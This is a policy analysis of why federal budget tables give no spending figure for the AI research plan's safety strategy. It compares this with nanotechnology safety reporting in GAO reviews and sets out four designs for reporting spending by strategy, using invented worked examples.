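The main argument for fixed categories is that they make spending comparable from year to year. NITRD's coordination office made this argument to PCAST for the 2013 review. Two years later the categories were still the same, and PCAST (2015) asked people in the program why. The most common answer was that OMB had given strong guidance not to change them. PCAST then spoke to budget staff at OMB and OSTP. It found no evidence of such guidance, and the staff strongly supported regular reviews of the categories.

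As a result, the budget tables couldn't show how much the government was spending on robotics research, even though the National Robotics Initiative was a presidential priority with a set of programs. The tables have a similar gap for AI safety.

Fairly soon after that review, in the fiscal 2017 budget cycle, NITRD began replacing its eight program areas with a new set of ten. It added the AI area within months of the 2019 executive order. PCAST's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021) found that NITRD wasn't coordinating research on microelectronics, and the next budget report, for fiscal 2022, had an electronics area.

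The age of the budget categories only partly explains why spending is not reported by strategy. The AI category began three years after the AI plan, so NITRD could have divided it by strategy from the start. It could still do so without changing the AI total, much as it already reports wireless research in a separate table.

A better argument for leaving the strategies out of the tables is that they are less stable than the program areas. Both updates of the plan added a strategy, and the 2023 edition also moved research between strategies. If agencies had reported spending by strategy, they would have had to re-sort their projects, which could have looked like a change in spending. A replacement plan is forthcoming, so a breakdown introduced this year might last for only one budget.

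PCAST's latest review, *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024), recommended redesigning the areas from scratch. It accepted that fixed areas help people track spending, but judged that the current ones were no longer relevant enough for policymakers. PCAST thought the areas reflected the state of information technology ten years earlier. It attributed this to the inertia of decisions that many agencies make together, and suggested that agencies were reluctant to disrupt their record keeping.

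PCAST's evidence for this inertia is strong, but it concerns program areas, not the strategies in the AI plan. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that the same inertia has prevented a breakdown by strategy.

### Projects with several aims

Many AI projects serve more than one strategy, so a breakdown would need a rule for assigning or dividing them. Without one, two officials could report the same program under different strategies, as happened with NIST's AI Safety Institute in 2024. This makes a precise figure hard to produce, but it isn't a convincing reason to have no figure. Program areas also overlap, and NITRD has agencies put each project in the area that fits it best.

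NITRD has struggled with a much simpler distinction than strategy, the one between research that advances computing and spending that merely uses it. PCAST has wanted the budget tables to separate the two since 2010. The Computing Research Association's *White House Offers Strong Show of Support for PCAST IT R&D Findings* (2010) gives an example from that year's review. NIH had reported more than $1 billion of computing research for fiscal 2009, but only 2 to 11 percent of it was research on information technology. The rest was mostly computing infrastructure for research in other fields.

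Based on those percentages, NIH's actual spending could have been as low as about $20 million. PCAST concluded in the same review that spending on computing research across the whole government was considerably lower than the official tallies.

Ed Lazowska, a University of Washington computer scientist who co-chaired the PCAST working group, called this kind of NIH spending appropriate and essential. In remarks quoted in the Computing Research Association's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011), he asked only that the budget categories make clear how much was going into advancing the field itself.

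Fourteen years later, PCAST still couldn't tell from the tables how much of NIH's large-scale data spending was research on data systems and how much was medical research that used them. It recommended that agencies divide each program area into four parts:

- research that advances the technology
- research that uses the technology for the agency's mission
- investment in infrastructure
- the cost of running infrastructure

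None of the four would isolate safety, but they show how far the tables are from a breakdown by strategy. An official can usually say whether a project studies AI or applies it to something else. Deciding which of nine overlapping strategies the project serves takes more judgment. If NITRD hasn't managed the easier division after 14 years of advice, it isn't surprising that it doesn't report spending by strategy.

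### The work of collecting figures

Some two dozen agencies report to NITRD, and each keeps its budget in its own way. In 2013 PCAST listed five obstacles to clear figures:

- Agencies organize their budgets differently, often by mission and not by scientific field. They answer to different committees in Congress, so they have little reason to adopt a common format.
- Some agencies count whole offices as computing research, while others ask each office every year what qualifies. The answers can vary with the person who gives them.
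- Outside high-end computing, agencies said they couldn't separate infrastructure from research.
- Some spending records weren't available in a suitable electronic form.
- Agencies had a reason to report too little, because those that report more computing research pay a larger share of the coordination office's costs.

The first two would directly affect a breakdown by strategy. An agency that budgets by mission might have a line for helicopter safety, and someone would have to read the project descriptions to see whether any of that money paid for AI research. If each office decided for itself which projects counted as safety research, the safety total could change when a new official classified them differently.

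The last obstacle matters less for reporting by strategy. An agency that divided its existing AI total among the strategies wouldn't be reporting any more computing research, so its bill shouldn't rise. It might still hesitate to look for safety projects it had never reported to NITRD, because adding them could raise its bill.

In its 2024 review, PCAST suggested that if four subcategories were too much work at first, agencies could begin with two, one for research that advances a technology and one for everything else. The coordination office is also small, with 17 staff at the time.

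The cost of reporting by strategy is probably a weaker explanation than it looks. Agencies already answer a yearly request for data on their programs, and the coordination office planned to put that information in an online inventory. NIH uses keywords and software to find relevant projects, which suggests that part of the sorting could be automated, though a person would still have to check what the projects were for. Figures from NSF and the Departments of Defense and Energy, which have most of the relevant money, would answer most of the question without any work by the National Archives.

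PCAST's reviews document well the difficulty of breaking down spending by strategy, but they don't indicate whether doing so would take each agency a week or a year.

### A plan that doesn't allocate money

Congress appropriates money to agencies, not to Strategy 4, and the AI plan leaves the agencies to decide how to spend it. Federal computing research as a whole is funded the same way. PCAST wrote in 2013 that there is "no NITRD budget, per se", only a summary of the relevant parts of agencies' budgets.

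The lack of a separate appropriation explains why the safety strategy has no budget line, but not why nobody adds up the spending afterward. Program areas such as robotics don't receive appropriations either, yet NITRD publishes a figure for each of them every year. It could in principle count safety spending the same way.

The 2020 act also weakens this explanation. It requires the agencies' committee to propose a coordinated budget with a balance of funding sufficient to meet the initiative's goals. The committee can hardly judge that balance without at least a rough estimate of what each goal receives. Either officials make such estimates and do not publish them, or they propose the budget without them.

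### The cybersecurity plan

Cybersecurity research also has its own federal plan, and the law behind that plan goes further than the AI act by calling for an implementation roadmap that links the plan's objectives to the work agencies are doing. The 2016 AI plan recommended something similar for AI, but the recommendation had no legal force.

A roadmap can list an agency's programs under an objective without giving their costs, as the 2024 lists did for AI. The budget supplement doesn't provide the missing amounts either. Its main tables have a single column for cyber security and privacy, as they do for AI, so they don't show how much went to each of the cybersecurity plan's objectives. A law requiring a roadmap for AI might therefore produce a better list of safety programs and still leave their funding unknown.

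### Political convenience

The remaining explanation is that officials like things as they are. An administration that says it supports AI safety can point to a strategy with that title and to a growing AI budget, and nobody can check how much of the growth went to safety. NITRD can say that its accounting "aligns" with the plan. Publishing a figure would invite awkward questions, because some members of Congress would consider an amount near the $100 million estimated for 2025 far too little, and others too much.

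Agencies also benefit from broad categories. PCAST observed in 2024 that the program areas seemed mainly to let agencies highlight their roles in researching or using current technology. With broad categories, an agency can look like a major funder of AI research even if most of its money goes to applying AI, an advantage it would lose if the tables were more detailed.

There is no direct evidence that anyone acted on these possible motives, and several facts count against the idea. None of the nine strategies has a published amount, so officials haven't singled out safety. The problems with NITRD's categories also predate the AI plan and have continued under presidents of both parties.

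The White House has done little to hide the problem, either. The director of OSTP co-chaired PCAST when it criticized the budget figures in 2013 and again in 2024. In 2024 the director was Arati Prabhakar, who had told Congress two years earlier that a larger computing request showed a commitment to safe machine learning. If she had been trying to protect claims like that, she would have had little reason to put her name to a review asking for more detailed figures.

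The Biden administration promoted AI safety heavily and would have benefited from publishing a large spending figure, but it published none. It may not have had a figure, or it may have had one and found it embarrassingly small. The first seems more likely, given how inconsistently officials sorted programs in 2024. A finished table of spending by strategy that the White House decided not to release, or a request from Congress for one that it turned down, would be better evidence of a deliberate choice.

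## What the missing figure hides

The budget tables give no figure for the safety strategy, so readers can't tell whether a change in AI spending affected safety research. For example, the President's fiscal 2026 request for AI research was about 33 percent below what agencies expected to spend in 2025. Under that request, safety research might have lost well over a third of its money or almost none of it, depending on which agency funded it and where that agency reported it.

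### The 2026 request

More than a third of the proposed cut was at NIH, which seems to fund little safety research. The table shows how the request would have changed funding at agencies more likely to support such research, using the National Science and Technology Council's figures in millions of dollars.

| Agency and category | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: core AI | 549.4 | 412.0 | −25% |
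| NSF: AI crosscut | 340.7 | 104.7 | −69% |
| NSF: cybersecurity part of the crosscut | 44.0 | 9.7 | −78% |
| DARPA: core AI | 323.9 | 241.8 | −25% |
| Defense Department without DARPA: core AI | 429.9 | 340.3 | −21% |
| Department of Energy without its nuclear weapons agency: core AI | 401.1 | 313.3 | −22% |
| Nuclear weapons agency: core AI | 79.9 | 82.3 | +3% |
| NIST: core AI | 47.1 | 47.8 | +1.5% |
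| Homeland Security: cybersecurity part of the crosscut | 23.4 | 31.0 | +32% |

Some of these changes are misleading. The Defense Department's 2025 figure includes $100 million in supplemental funds, and without them its core AI funding would rise by 3 percent. Homeland Security's AI-related cybersecurity budget grows by $7.6 million, while its whole cybersecurity budget grows by $1.3 million. Most of the AI increase comes from the department counting 84 percent of its cybersecurity budget as AI, up from 66 percent in 2025.

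The differences within NSF matter most for safety research, because NSF could reasonably report the same project under more than one category. Suppose it spent $10 million in 2025 on a project to stop AI models from leaking the private data they learned from. By NITRD's rule this is core AI, since the problem is unique to AI. But if the money came through a cybersecurity program, NSF might well report it under cyber security and privacy, where the request would cut NSF's budget by 71 percent, from $109.9 million to $32.2 million.

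If NSF cut every project in a program area by the same percentage, the result in millions of dollars would be:

| | Reported under AI | Reported under cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Project's funding in 2025 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Project's funding in 2026 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Amount in the AI total for 2025 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Amount in the AI total for 2026 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

The project would have $4.6 million less for the same research in 2026 if NSF had reported it under cybersecurity. The AI total would also exaggerate the cut. NSF counted 40 percent of its cybersecurity spending as AI in 2025 but only 30 percent in the 2026 request, so the cybersecurity part of its AI crosscut falls by 78 percent instead of 71. Anyone who applied the 78 percent cut to the whole project would wrongly conclude that it had $2.2 million left.

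Real cuts wouldn't be proportional. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for almost the same total as the 2026 request and estimates that it would fund about 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in NSF's 2025 plan, while the average grant would grow from $192,400 to $218,800 a year. Most projects would get nothing, and the rest would get slightly more than before. The amounts in the example are therefore best read as averages over many projects. The budget tables would have looked the same whether NSF had protected every safety grant or ended all of them.

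### What Congress did

Congress didn't accept the proposed cuts to NSF. The President requested $3.9 billion for the agency in 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, only about 1 percent less than NSF's 2025 plan. NSF published the appropriation in April 2026. The budget supplement came out in May and still listed only the requested amounts, so its 2026 figures for NSF were already out of date.

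The appropriation doesn't show what happened to funding for AI research, let alone for AI safety. NSF's AI figure for 2026 was still "TBD" in April. In July, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the next budget, used 2025 amounts for NSF's priority research areas because the agency had given no 2026 estimates. If NSF devoted the same share of its budget to AI as in its 2025 plan, it would spend about $957 million in 2026, about 46% more than the $655 million it had requested.

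NSF may not spend all the money as planned, either. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that lawmakers at the July hearing pressed OSTP director Michael Kratsios about almost $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up, and about why the money allocated so far in 2026 differed so much from the plans. Kratsios replied that he didn't know the details. The project in the example might have kept its full $10 million, or its grant might be among those NSF is holding up.

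### Growth, balance and dependence on a few agencies

Safety has been one of the plan's strategies since 2016, but official figures don't show whether spending on it has grown since then. The growth in total AI spending doesn't settle the question. If safety research had received 3 percent of AI spending in 2021 and 2 percent in 2024, its funding would still have risen from about $74 million to $78 million because the total grew so much. Safety research would have grown in dollars while falling behind the rest of AI spending.

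Congress has had much better information about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. OSTP oversees that research program too, and since fiscal 2005 agencies have separately reported what they spend on its environmental, health and safety risks. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), a review by Congress's audit agency, the reported amount for 2006 was $37.7 million, or 3 percent of all federal nanotechnology research spending. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that the reported amount had reached about $90 million by 2010, or 5 percent, so legislators could see that safety's share had grown. The program still reports a similar category, now called "responsible development", according to Bergeson and Hutton's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

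The nanotechnology figures also show that in 2006 agencies spent about $8.50 on developing nanomaterials for every dollar they spent on safety. The equivalent comparison for AI would be between safety research and research that makes AI systems more capable, but the tables have neither figure. Dividing a safety estimate by the AI total doesn't give this ratio, because much of the total pays for using AI in medicine, farming and other fields.

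NSF's description of its AI research shows why an outsider can't easily separate spending on safety from other AI spending. The agency lists "explainability and robustness" among the foundational topics it planned to fund in 2026, along with computer vision, robotics and faster hardware, but gives no amount for any of them.

It is also unclear how much federal AI safety research depends on one or two agencies. For nanotechnology, GAO could report that NSF alone supplied 56 percent of the safety money. The 2026 request proposed cutting NSF's AI total by 42 percent. If NSF supplied 56 percent of a $100 million AI safety budget, a 42 percent cut to its share would remove about $23.5 million. If NSF supplied 20 percent, the same cut would remove about $8.4 million.

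The small part of safety spending that is public may give the wrong impression. The President's 2027 budget would add $16 million for NIST's AI center. According to the House Science Committee, $11 million of this is for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million is for work that includes publishing evaluations of the most advanced models. But the same budget has $310 million less for AI at NSF than the agency's 2025 plan. If more than about 5 percent of that $310 million paid for safety research, the loss at NSF would exceed the gain at NIST. Five percent is well within the plausible range, so the 2027 request could either increase or cut the two agencies' combined funding for safety research.

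### New money or new labels

Official statements about the 2026 budget conflict even on AI as a whole. According to a White House factsheet quoted in Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the budget "maintains funding" for AI and quantum research at "key agencies". NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* shows the agency's AI funding rising slightly, while NITRD's tables show it falling steeply. NSF requested the same amount, $655.23 million, for 2027, but this was a 32 percent cut because the comparison was with 2025 instead of 2024.

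These statements can all be true, since they use different baselines and definitions. But NSF's figures also suggest that some of the protected AI money was existing research under a new label. NSF gives amounts for each of its directorates, the divisions that fund different fields of science, both for AI and for all the computing research they report to NITRD. In millions of dollars:

| Part of NSF | AI, 2024 plan | All computing, 2024 plan | AI, 2026 request | All computing, 2026 request |
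|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.18 | 989.35 | 284.54 | 346.27 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 79.00 | 50.00 | 69.50 |
| Geosciences programs | 1.95 | 20.95 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 73.07 | 217.53 | 90.07 | 90.07 |

In the last two rows, the AI and computing figures for 2026 are identical. Either these directorates planned to stop all computing research that wasn't about AI, or they had begun to count all their remaining computing research as AI. The second explanation seems more likely for geosciences, because its AI figure grows twelvefold while its computing total grows by only $3 million. The computing directorate is probably the most important of the four for safety, and its AI funding falls by 17 percent. A small rise in NSF's AI total could therefore have coincided with a cut to AI safety research.

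Agencies could relabel safety research just as easily. The latest budget supplement mentions the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, which seems to reflect the administration's stated priorities. That description would fit whether NSF started ten new projects on these subjects or kept ten old grants on explainable AI and called them interpretability research. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know how much the government spent on such work before the wording changed.

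### Pledges about the total

When the government publishes only a total for AI research spending, politicians make promises about that total. In February 2020 the White House committed to doubling nondefense research spending on AI and quantum information science by 2022. It could set a goal for AI because NITRD had just published the first figure for nondefense AI research, about $1 billion for 2020, which the White House called a benchmark for future budgets.

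People outside government could check whether the AI half of the pledge was on course. FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies* reports that the administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2022, up from $1.5 billion enacted for 2021. Congress provided $1.73 billion for 2022. How far this fell short depends on which 2020 figure one doubles. Amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the middle baseline comes from AI Business' *White House to increase non-defense AI spending to $1.5b in 2021*.

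| 2020 baseline | Amount | Twice that amount | 2022 funding relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 974 | 1,947 | 1.8 times |
| Enacted, as estimated in early 2020 | 1,118 | 2,236 | 1.5 times |
| Actual | 1,437 | 2,873 | 1.2 times |

The government missed the doubling target on every baseline, though the administration that set it was no longer writing the budgets. Even meeting the target would not have shown whether spending on AI safety rose, because the whole increase could have gone to other AI programs. According to AI Business, the White House's 2021 budget raised AI research at the Department of Agriculture from $4 million to $112 million. That $108 million increase was a ninth of what the doubling required. Much of it was presumably the $100 million the White House announced for a grants program on advanced technology, "including AI", in farming.

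Later goals have had the same form. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, proposed doubling nondefense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The 2026 request for nondefense agencies was about $2.2 billion. In July 2026 Kratsios announced $5 billion to promote AI in science, including research awards, datasets and facilities, according to Kovac. That is more than agencies reported for all AI research in 2025, though it might cover several years or include money that NITRD doesn't count as AI. Its stated purpose is to use AI for science, and safety research could get any share of it or none.

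### The case against a safety figure

One risk of publishing a safety figure is that it could be wrong, as the nanotechnology figure was. GAO examined 119 projects that agencies had reported as safety research in 2006 and found that 22 were mainly about something else. Many of those explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. The 22 projects accounted for about $7 million of the reported $37.7 million. An AI figure could contain the same mistake, since officials have already listed, under the plan's safety strategy, projects that use AI to protect something else.

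Still, an error of about a fifth is small compared with the current uncertainty about AI safety spending, where the high estimate for the middle definition is five times the low one. GAO could also find and measure the mistakes, because agencies had lists of the projects behind the total. Outsiders have no list of AI safety projects with dollar amounts, so they can't correct an estimate this way.

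A second objection is that agencies would relabel ordinary research as safety research to please Congress. The nanotechnology evidence is mixed. Officials told GAO they had put the doubtful projects under safety because no other category fit better. That sounds more like a problem with the reporting categories than an attempt to inflate the figure. GAO recommended clearer guidance, but OSTP never issued any, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. In its 2012 review, GAO again found that 18 percent of the projects it examined weren't clearly about safety risks.

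That is almost exactly the share GAO had found for 2006, although reported spending had more than doubled. If the doubtful projects also received a similar share of the money in both years, spending on genuine safety research rose from about $31 million to $74 million, and relabeling explains little of the growth. This is only a rough check, because GAO also found that agencies hadn't always reported comparable data. AI safety is a more political subject than nanotechnology was, so agencies may be more tempted to relabel research. But they can already relabel research as AI, and NSF's directorates may have done so. A safety figure backed by a project list would at least let an auditor detect relabeling.

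The hardest objection to answer is that a safety figure would undervalue safety work within general research. GAO gives the example of NIH projects on delivering drugs with nanomaterials, which produced useful information on how the materials interact with the body's cells. NIH left them out of the safety total because safety wasn't their main purpose. Much AI research is similar. A better method for finding software errors might prevent more accidents than a grant with "safety" in its title. If Congress judged agencies by the labeled amount, agencies might move money from such general work to projects labeled as safety, which would raise the published figure but make the research less useful.

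A second figure for research with several aims would reduce this problem but not remove it, because officials would still have to decide which general research to include. Leaving safety research unlabeled, however, doesn't protect it. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's AI crosscut by 69 percent. That crosscut probably includes some of this mixed research, and nobody outside the agency could have said how much safety work the cut would affect.

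Finally, a spending figure measures effort, and Congress presumably cares more about results. By 2010 it knew that agencies were reporting $90 million a year for nanotechnology safety. It didn't know whether that was enough because, as GAO pointed out, the program's strategy documents lacked performance targets and an adequate estimate of what the necessary research would cost. GAO recommended that OSTP estimate the cost of the research and report on its progress, which would give Congress something to compare the spending figure with.

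## How spending by strategy could be reported

Four designs could produce an official figure for the safety strategy:

- a safety line inside the AI program area
- a safety percentage for every program
- a published list of programs with amounts
- a crosswalk, a table that converts amounts from program areas into strategies

Federal agencies have already used designs similar to all four of these for other subjects. A budget office could probably produce the safety line fastest. The list would be the most useful, because anyone could calculate the other three from it. None of the designs clearly needs a new law, since the director of OSTP already sets the program areas.

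### A safety line inside the AI area

The program area for communication networks has a sub-area called advanced wireless research, the only sub-area in the current system. NITRD defines it in one sentence, as spectrum-related research that promotes efficient use of the airwaves. In the May 2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council gives wireless research its own table, with a figure for each agency. Subtracting those amounts from the program area's total leaves the spending on all other network research, in millions of dollars:

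| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless research | 363.3 | 741.8 | 173.6 |
| Other network research | 513.7 | 482.2 | 398.6 |
| Whole program area | 877.0 | 1,224.0 | 572.2 |

Readers can therefore see where the 2026 request would cut, which they can't do for AI safety. Wireless research would lose 77 percent of its money and other network research 17 percent. Much of the wireless cut would come from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, whose wireless funding would drop from $413.9 million to $24.9 million. Wireless research at the other agencies would still lose 55 percent.

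A safety sub-area could work the same way. Each of the 19 agencies that reported core AI spending for 2025 would add one number per year to the figures it already sends to NITRD.

The numbers might be rough, though. NSF's wireless figure is 80 percent of its spending on communication networks in 2025 and 90 percent in the 2026 request, to within rounding. NIST reports exactly $8.7 million for wireless in all three years. These look more like estimates than sums of projects. Rounding to the nearest ten percent would distort a safety figure much more, because safety is probably a small share of a large budget. If the true share were 4 percent, NSF would report zero. If NSF reported ten percent of its core AI spending in 2025, that would be $55 million, over half of the $100 million estimated for the whole government.

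A sub-area would also miss safety research that agencies report under robotics, cybersecurity or any other program area.

The nanotechnology program started with the same design, with safety research in a program area called "societal dimensions" alongside education and ethics. After concern about the risks grew, the agencies began reporting safety research separately from education and ethics in fiscal 2005. According to GAO, the program made safety a full program area in December 2007. AI safety could also start as a sub-area and become a separate area later if the figure proved useful.

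The nanotechnology program also made a mistake that NITRD could avoid. Until 2004 it had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The program dropped that category when it adopted new program areas, but the projects continued, and some ended up under safety as a result. The AI equivalent is research that uses AI to protect something else, such as a filter for scam emails. Under NITRD's guidance, AI for cybersecurity already belongs in the cybersecurity area, but there is no such rule for AI that inspects aircraft engines or predicts floods. The definition of a safety sub-area should specify where that research belongs.

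### A percentage for each program

With a percentage method, an agency would enter each program once, in its usual area, and then estimate what percentage of the program's AI research serves each strategy. The program's safety spending would then count whichever area the agency reported it in. The AI crosscut already works this way for AI as a whole.

The main difficulty is that someone who knows the program has to judge what share of it is safety research, and there may be no records to base that judgment on. NIH seems to apply fixed percentages to its crosscut figures. If it did the same for safety, its estimates wouldn't show whether safety research had grown or shrunk.

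Agencies also differ on whether to split a project's cost between categories. GAO found that when only part of a project was about nanotechnology safety, NIST and NSF counted only that part of its cost as safety spending. NIH policy required the full cost of a single project to go into one program area, although separate parts of a larger grant could go into different areas. If 40 percent of a $5 million project were safety research, NSF would report $2 million for safety, while NIH would report either $5 million or nothing. A government-wide total would therefore add up figures calculated in different ways.

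For AI, a workable rule would be to split a project only if its parts have separate budgets or staff, and otherwise to classify it by its main aim. This would lose some detail, but agencies would be more likely to classify similar projects the same way.

Agencies using percentages could report more than one figure, since a single figure would undervalue safety work within general research. The nanotechnology agencies have reported safety spending in two ways. Their yearly figure covered research whose main purpose was safety. For a 2011 research strategy, the President's budget office, OMB, asked them for more detailed figures and explicitly included research with other main purposes. AI agencies could likewise report one amount for programs mainly about safety and another for all programs with a safety aim, roughly matching the middle and broad definitions.

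### How money gets counted twice

The three programs below are invented, with costs in millions of dollars. The last three columns divide each program's AI research among the strategies it serves.

| Program | Program area | Full cost | AI part | Strategy 1: long-term research | Strategy 3: ethics | Strategy 4: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping attackers from exploiting flaws in an AI system's goals | AI | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
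| Teaching warehouse robots to work near people | Robotics | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Finding errors and bias in AI medical advice | AI | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **20** | **1** | **3** | **16** |

Half of the robot program is mechanical engineering, so only $4 million of it is AI research. Of that, $3 million pays for research on avoiding collisions caused by the robots' learned behavior, and $1 million pays for improving learning methods in general.

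Double counting arises if agencies enter a program's full cost under every strategy it serves. Safety would then get $24 million, long-term research $8 million and ethics $6 million, for a total of $38 million, although the programs cost only $24 million. Requiring each program's strategy amounts to add up to its AI part, as they do in the table, would prevent this. A spreadsheet could check the sums automatically.

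The $24 million is still useful as the amount spent on programs with any safety aim, but it can't be added to the figures for other strategies. It therefore belongs in a separate table with a warning.

Combining tables can also count the same money twice. The $20 million divided among the strategies is already part of the $24 million in the AI and robotics columns, so adding the two would wrongly give $44 million.

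The safety total in the example also depends on how the reporting is designed. A sub-area inside the AI area would show $13 million for safety, because it would miss the robot program. If the medical program belonged to NIH, which doesn't split single projects, all $6 million would be counted as either ethics or safety, making the safety total $13 million or $19 million.

### A published list with amounts

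The table of invented programs is also a small example of a published list. The November 2024 appendix already groups AI programs by strategy, so it mainly lacks a column for spending.

GAO obtained a list of nanotechnology safety projects and their costs from seven agencies. The list covered 236 projects from fiscal 2010, totaling $91.4 million. That was close to the officially reported total of $90.2 million for all agencies, although four of the seven gave GAO figures that differed from the published ones.

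In its earlier review, GAO also used the list to compare projects from 2006 with the research needs that agencies had ranked by priority. Of 25 projects on nanomaterials in the environment, three addressed the highest-ranked need and 11 addressed the fourth-ranked one. A similar list of AI projects could show how much research concerns human control of AI and how much concerns outside attackers. Readers who disagreed with the official definition of safety could apply their own to the list.

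A list has to use one kind of budget figure throughout. OMB officials told GAO that agencies were reporting budget authority, the legal power to commit money. But agency officials generally said they had reported obligations, the amounts committed. The two can differ a great deal in a single year. NIST reported $43.4 million of stimulus money for nanotechnology in 2009, but it committed only $6 million of that in 2009 and the rest in 2010.

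A list also has to be kept up to date. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health gave an estimate for 2010 because OMB had asked for the data early. The institute later supplied the correct amount, but the nanotechnology program's website still showed the estimate in February 2012.

Searching project descriptions for keywords would save time but miss some research. NIH used keywords to compile its nanotechnology list, and GAO found that the search had missed a $35,044 safety subproject because its description contained none of the keywords. The amount is trivial, but a search could also miss a large AI safety grant whose description doesn't use the word "safety".

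The work seems manageable for named programs. At two hours for each of the appendix's 231 or so AI entries, the list would take one person about 12 weeks, and the agencies would share the work. But some entries are very large, such as NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, and someone would have to read their individual grants to find the ones about AI safety. If agencies had to break down every program above a set size, such as $10 million, a few large entries would not obscure how most of the money is spent. The published list would probably have to leave out classified research, as the budget tables do.

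### A crosswalk from program areas to strategies

A crosswalk would show how much of each program area's AI money serves each strategy. For the three invented programs, in millions of dollars, it would look like this:

| Program area | Strategy 1 | Strategy 3 | Strategy 4 | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Robotics | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **16** | **20** |

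In April 2026, NIST proposed replacing the three lines of its main research account with seven research and service programs. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* includes a crosswalk, with one table giving the 2027 request under the old lines, including $649.0 million for laboratory programs, and another giving it under the new programs. The House Science Committee referred its members to these tables in its July briefing.

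But NIST published only the totals under each structure, which correspond to the bottom row and right-hand column above. For each old line, it said only that it had split the work among the seven new programs. Readers can't tell how much of the $649.0 million went to quantum research or to fire safety. A similar crosswalk for AI would give a total for the safety strategy without showing which program areas the money came from.

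NIST's tables also contain small discrepancies. The total under the old structure is $36,000 higher than under the new one. The crosswalk lists $171.3 million for critical and emerging technologies, while the request lists $173.0 million. These differences hardly matter for a budget of over $700 million, but they suggest that the tables were prepared separately. If NITRD calculated a crosswalk directly from a program list, the totals would match.

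Most usefully, NIST's crosswalk restates 2025 and 2026 spending under the new programs, so readers can still compare years. OSTP will face the same problem of comparing years when it replaces the AI research plan. If the new plan merged safety with evaluation, for example, a crosswalk could restate earlier budgets under the merged strategy. Without a crosswalk, safety figures from before and after the change of plan would not be comparable.

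A budget office could also make a crosswalk without a list by assuming that some percentage of each program area goes to safety. That would be quick, but the result would be no better than an outside estimate and would look more authoritative than it was.

### Testing whether officials agree

Whichever design NITRD chose, the figure would depend on how officials classified research. A simple test of consistency is to have two offices classify the same projects without seeing each other's answers.

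Suppose two offices review the same 200 AI projects and each labels 20 as safety research, but only 12 projects are on both lists. The offices agree about 184 projects, or 92 percent, but most of those are projects that obviously have nothing to do with safety. Of the 28 projects that at least one office labeled safety research, they agree on only 12. Two offices that each picked 20 projects at random would be expected to agree about 82 percent of the 200. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.56 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

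The test has to compare project lists because comparing the totals wouldn't reveal this problem. If all the projects cost the same, both offices would report the same amount for safety even though they disagreed about many of the projects included in it.

GAO's nanotechnology reviews are the closest real example. In the 2008 review, its staff independently read project abstracts and grant applications, then discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and sometimes changed their minds. The 2012 review showed large differences between agencies. GAO found it unclear whether safety was the main purpose of:

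- 3 of 58 projects at NIH
- 20 of 49 at NSF
- 6 of 11 at NIST

NSF officials said they had included projects with some relevance to safety, even though the official definition required safety to be their main purpose. Better training wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the officials were applying a different rule. A test on a small sample could have revealed the difference before NSF's figures were published.

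GAO's reviews mostly checked projects that agencies had already labeled as safety research, so they were better at finding wrongly included projects than missing ones. A similar review of AI spending should also sample unlabeled projects, especially in robotics and cybersecurity. If 2 percent of $1 billion in unlabeled AI research were safety research, the official figure would be $20 million too low.

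Some disagreements about how to classify research need a written ruling, which NITRD could publish alongside its definitions, as it already does for machine vision and robots. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that the law requires it to evaluate a drug's safety and effectiveness in relation to each other, so research on a nanotechnology drug may not separate clearly into safety and effectiveness. Medical AI raises the same problem, because testing whether a system finds tumors accurately also tests whether it might harm a patient. Where officials still disagreed, NITRD could publish a low and a high spending figure.

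### What people have proposed

The 2025 request for comments on the new AI research plan gave people a good chance to propose better budget reporting. In the published summaries of their comments, two think tanks discuss what to fund but don't ask the government to report spending by strategy.

CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) argues that federal money should go partly to research that companies have little commercial reason to fund or publish. It notes that US firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. CNAS doesn't make this point, but reporting spending by strategy would help show whether the much smaller federal budget is funding that research.

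IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* proposes four research goals:

- better security, reliability and testing of AI models
- secure supply chains and infrastructure
- ways to monitor the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries
- safe systems of many interacting AI agents

Most of this fits the current safety strategy, but monitoring adversaries doesn't. If OSTP adopted the goals as strategies, agencies would have to reclassify their research, which is another reason to keep a list of programs. IAPS has also surveyed experts on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, which could be a starting point for more detailed labels, though 105 is too many for a budget table.

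These are only two of the 332 responses, so others may have asked for better reporting. The closest known proposal is still PCAST's 2024 recommendation to divide each program area's spending into four kinds, none of which would isolate safety.

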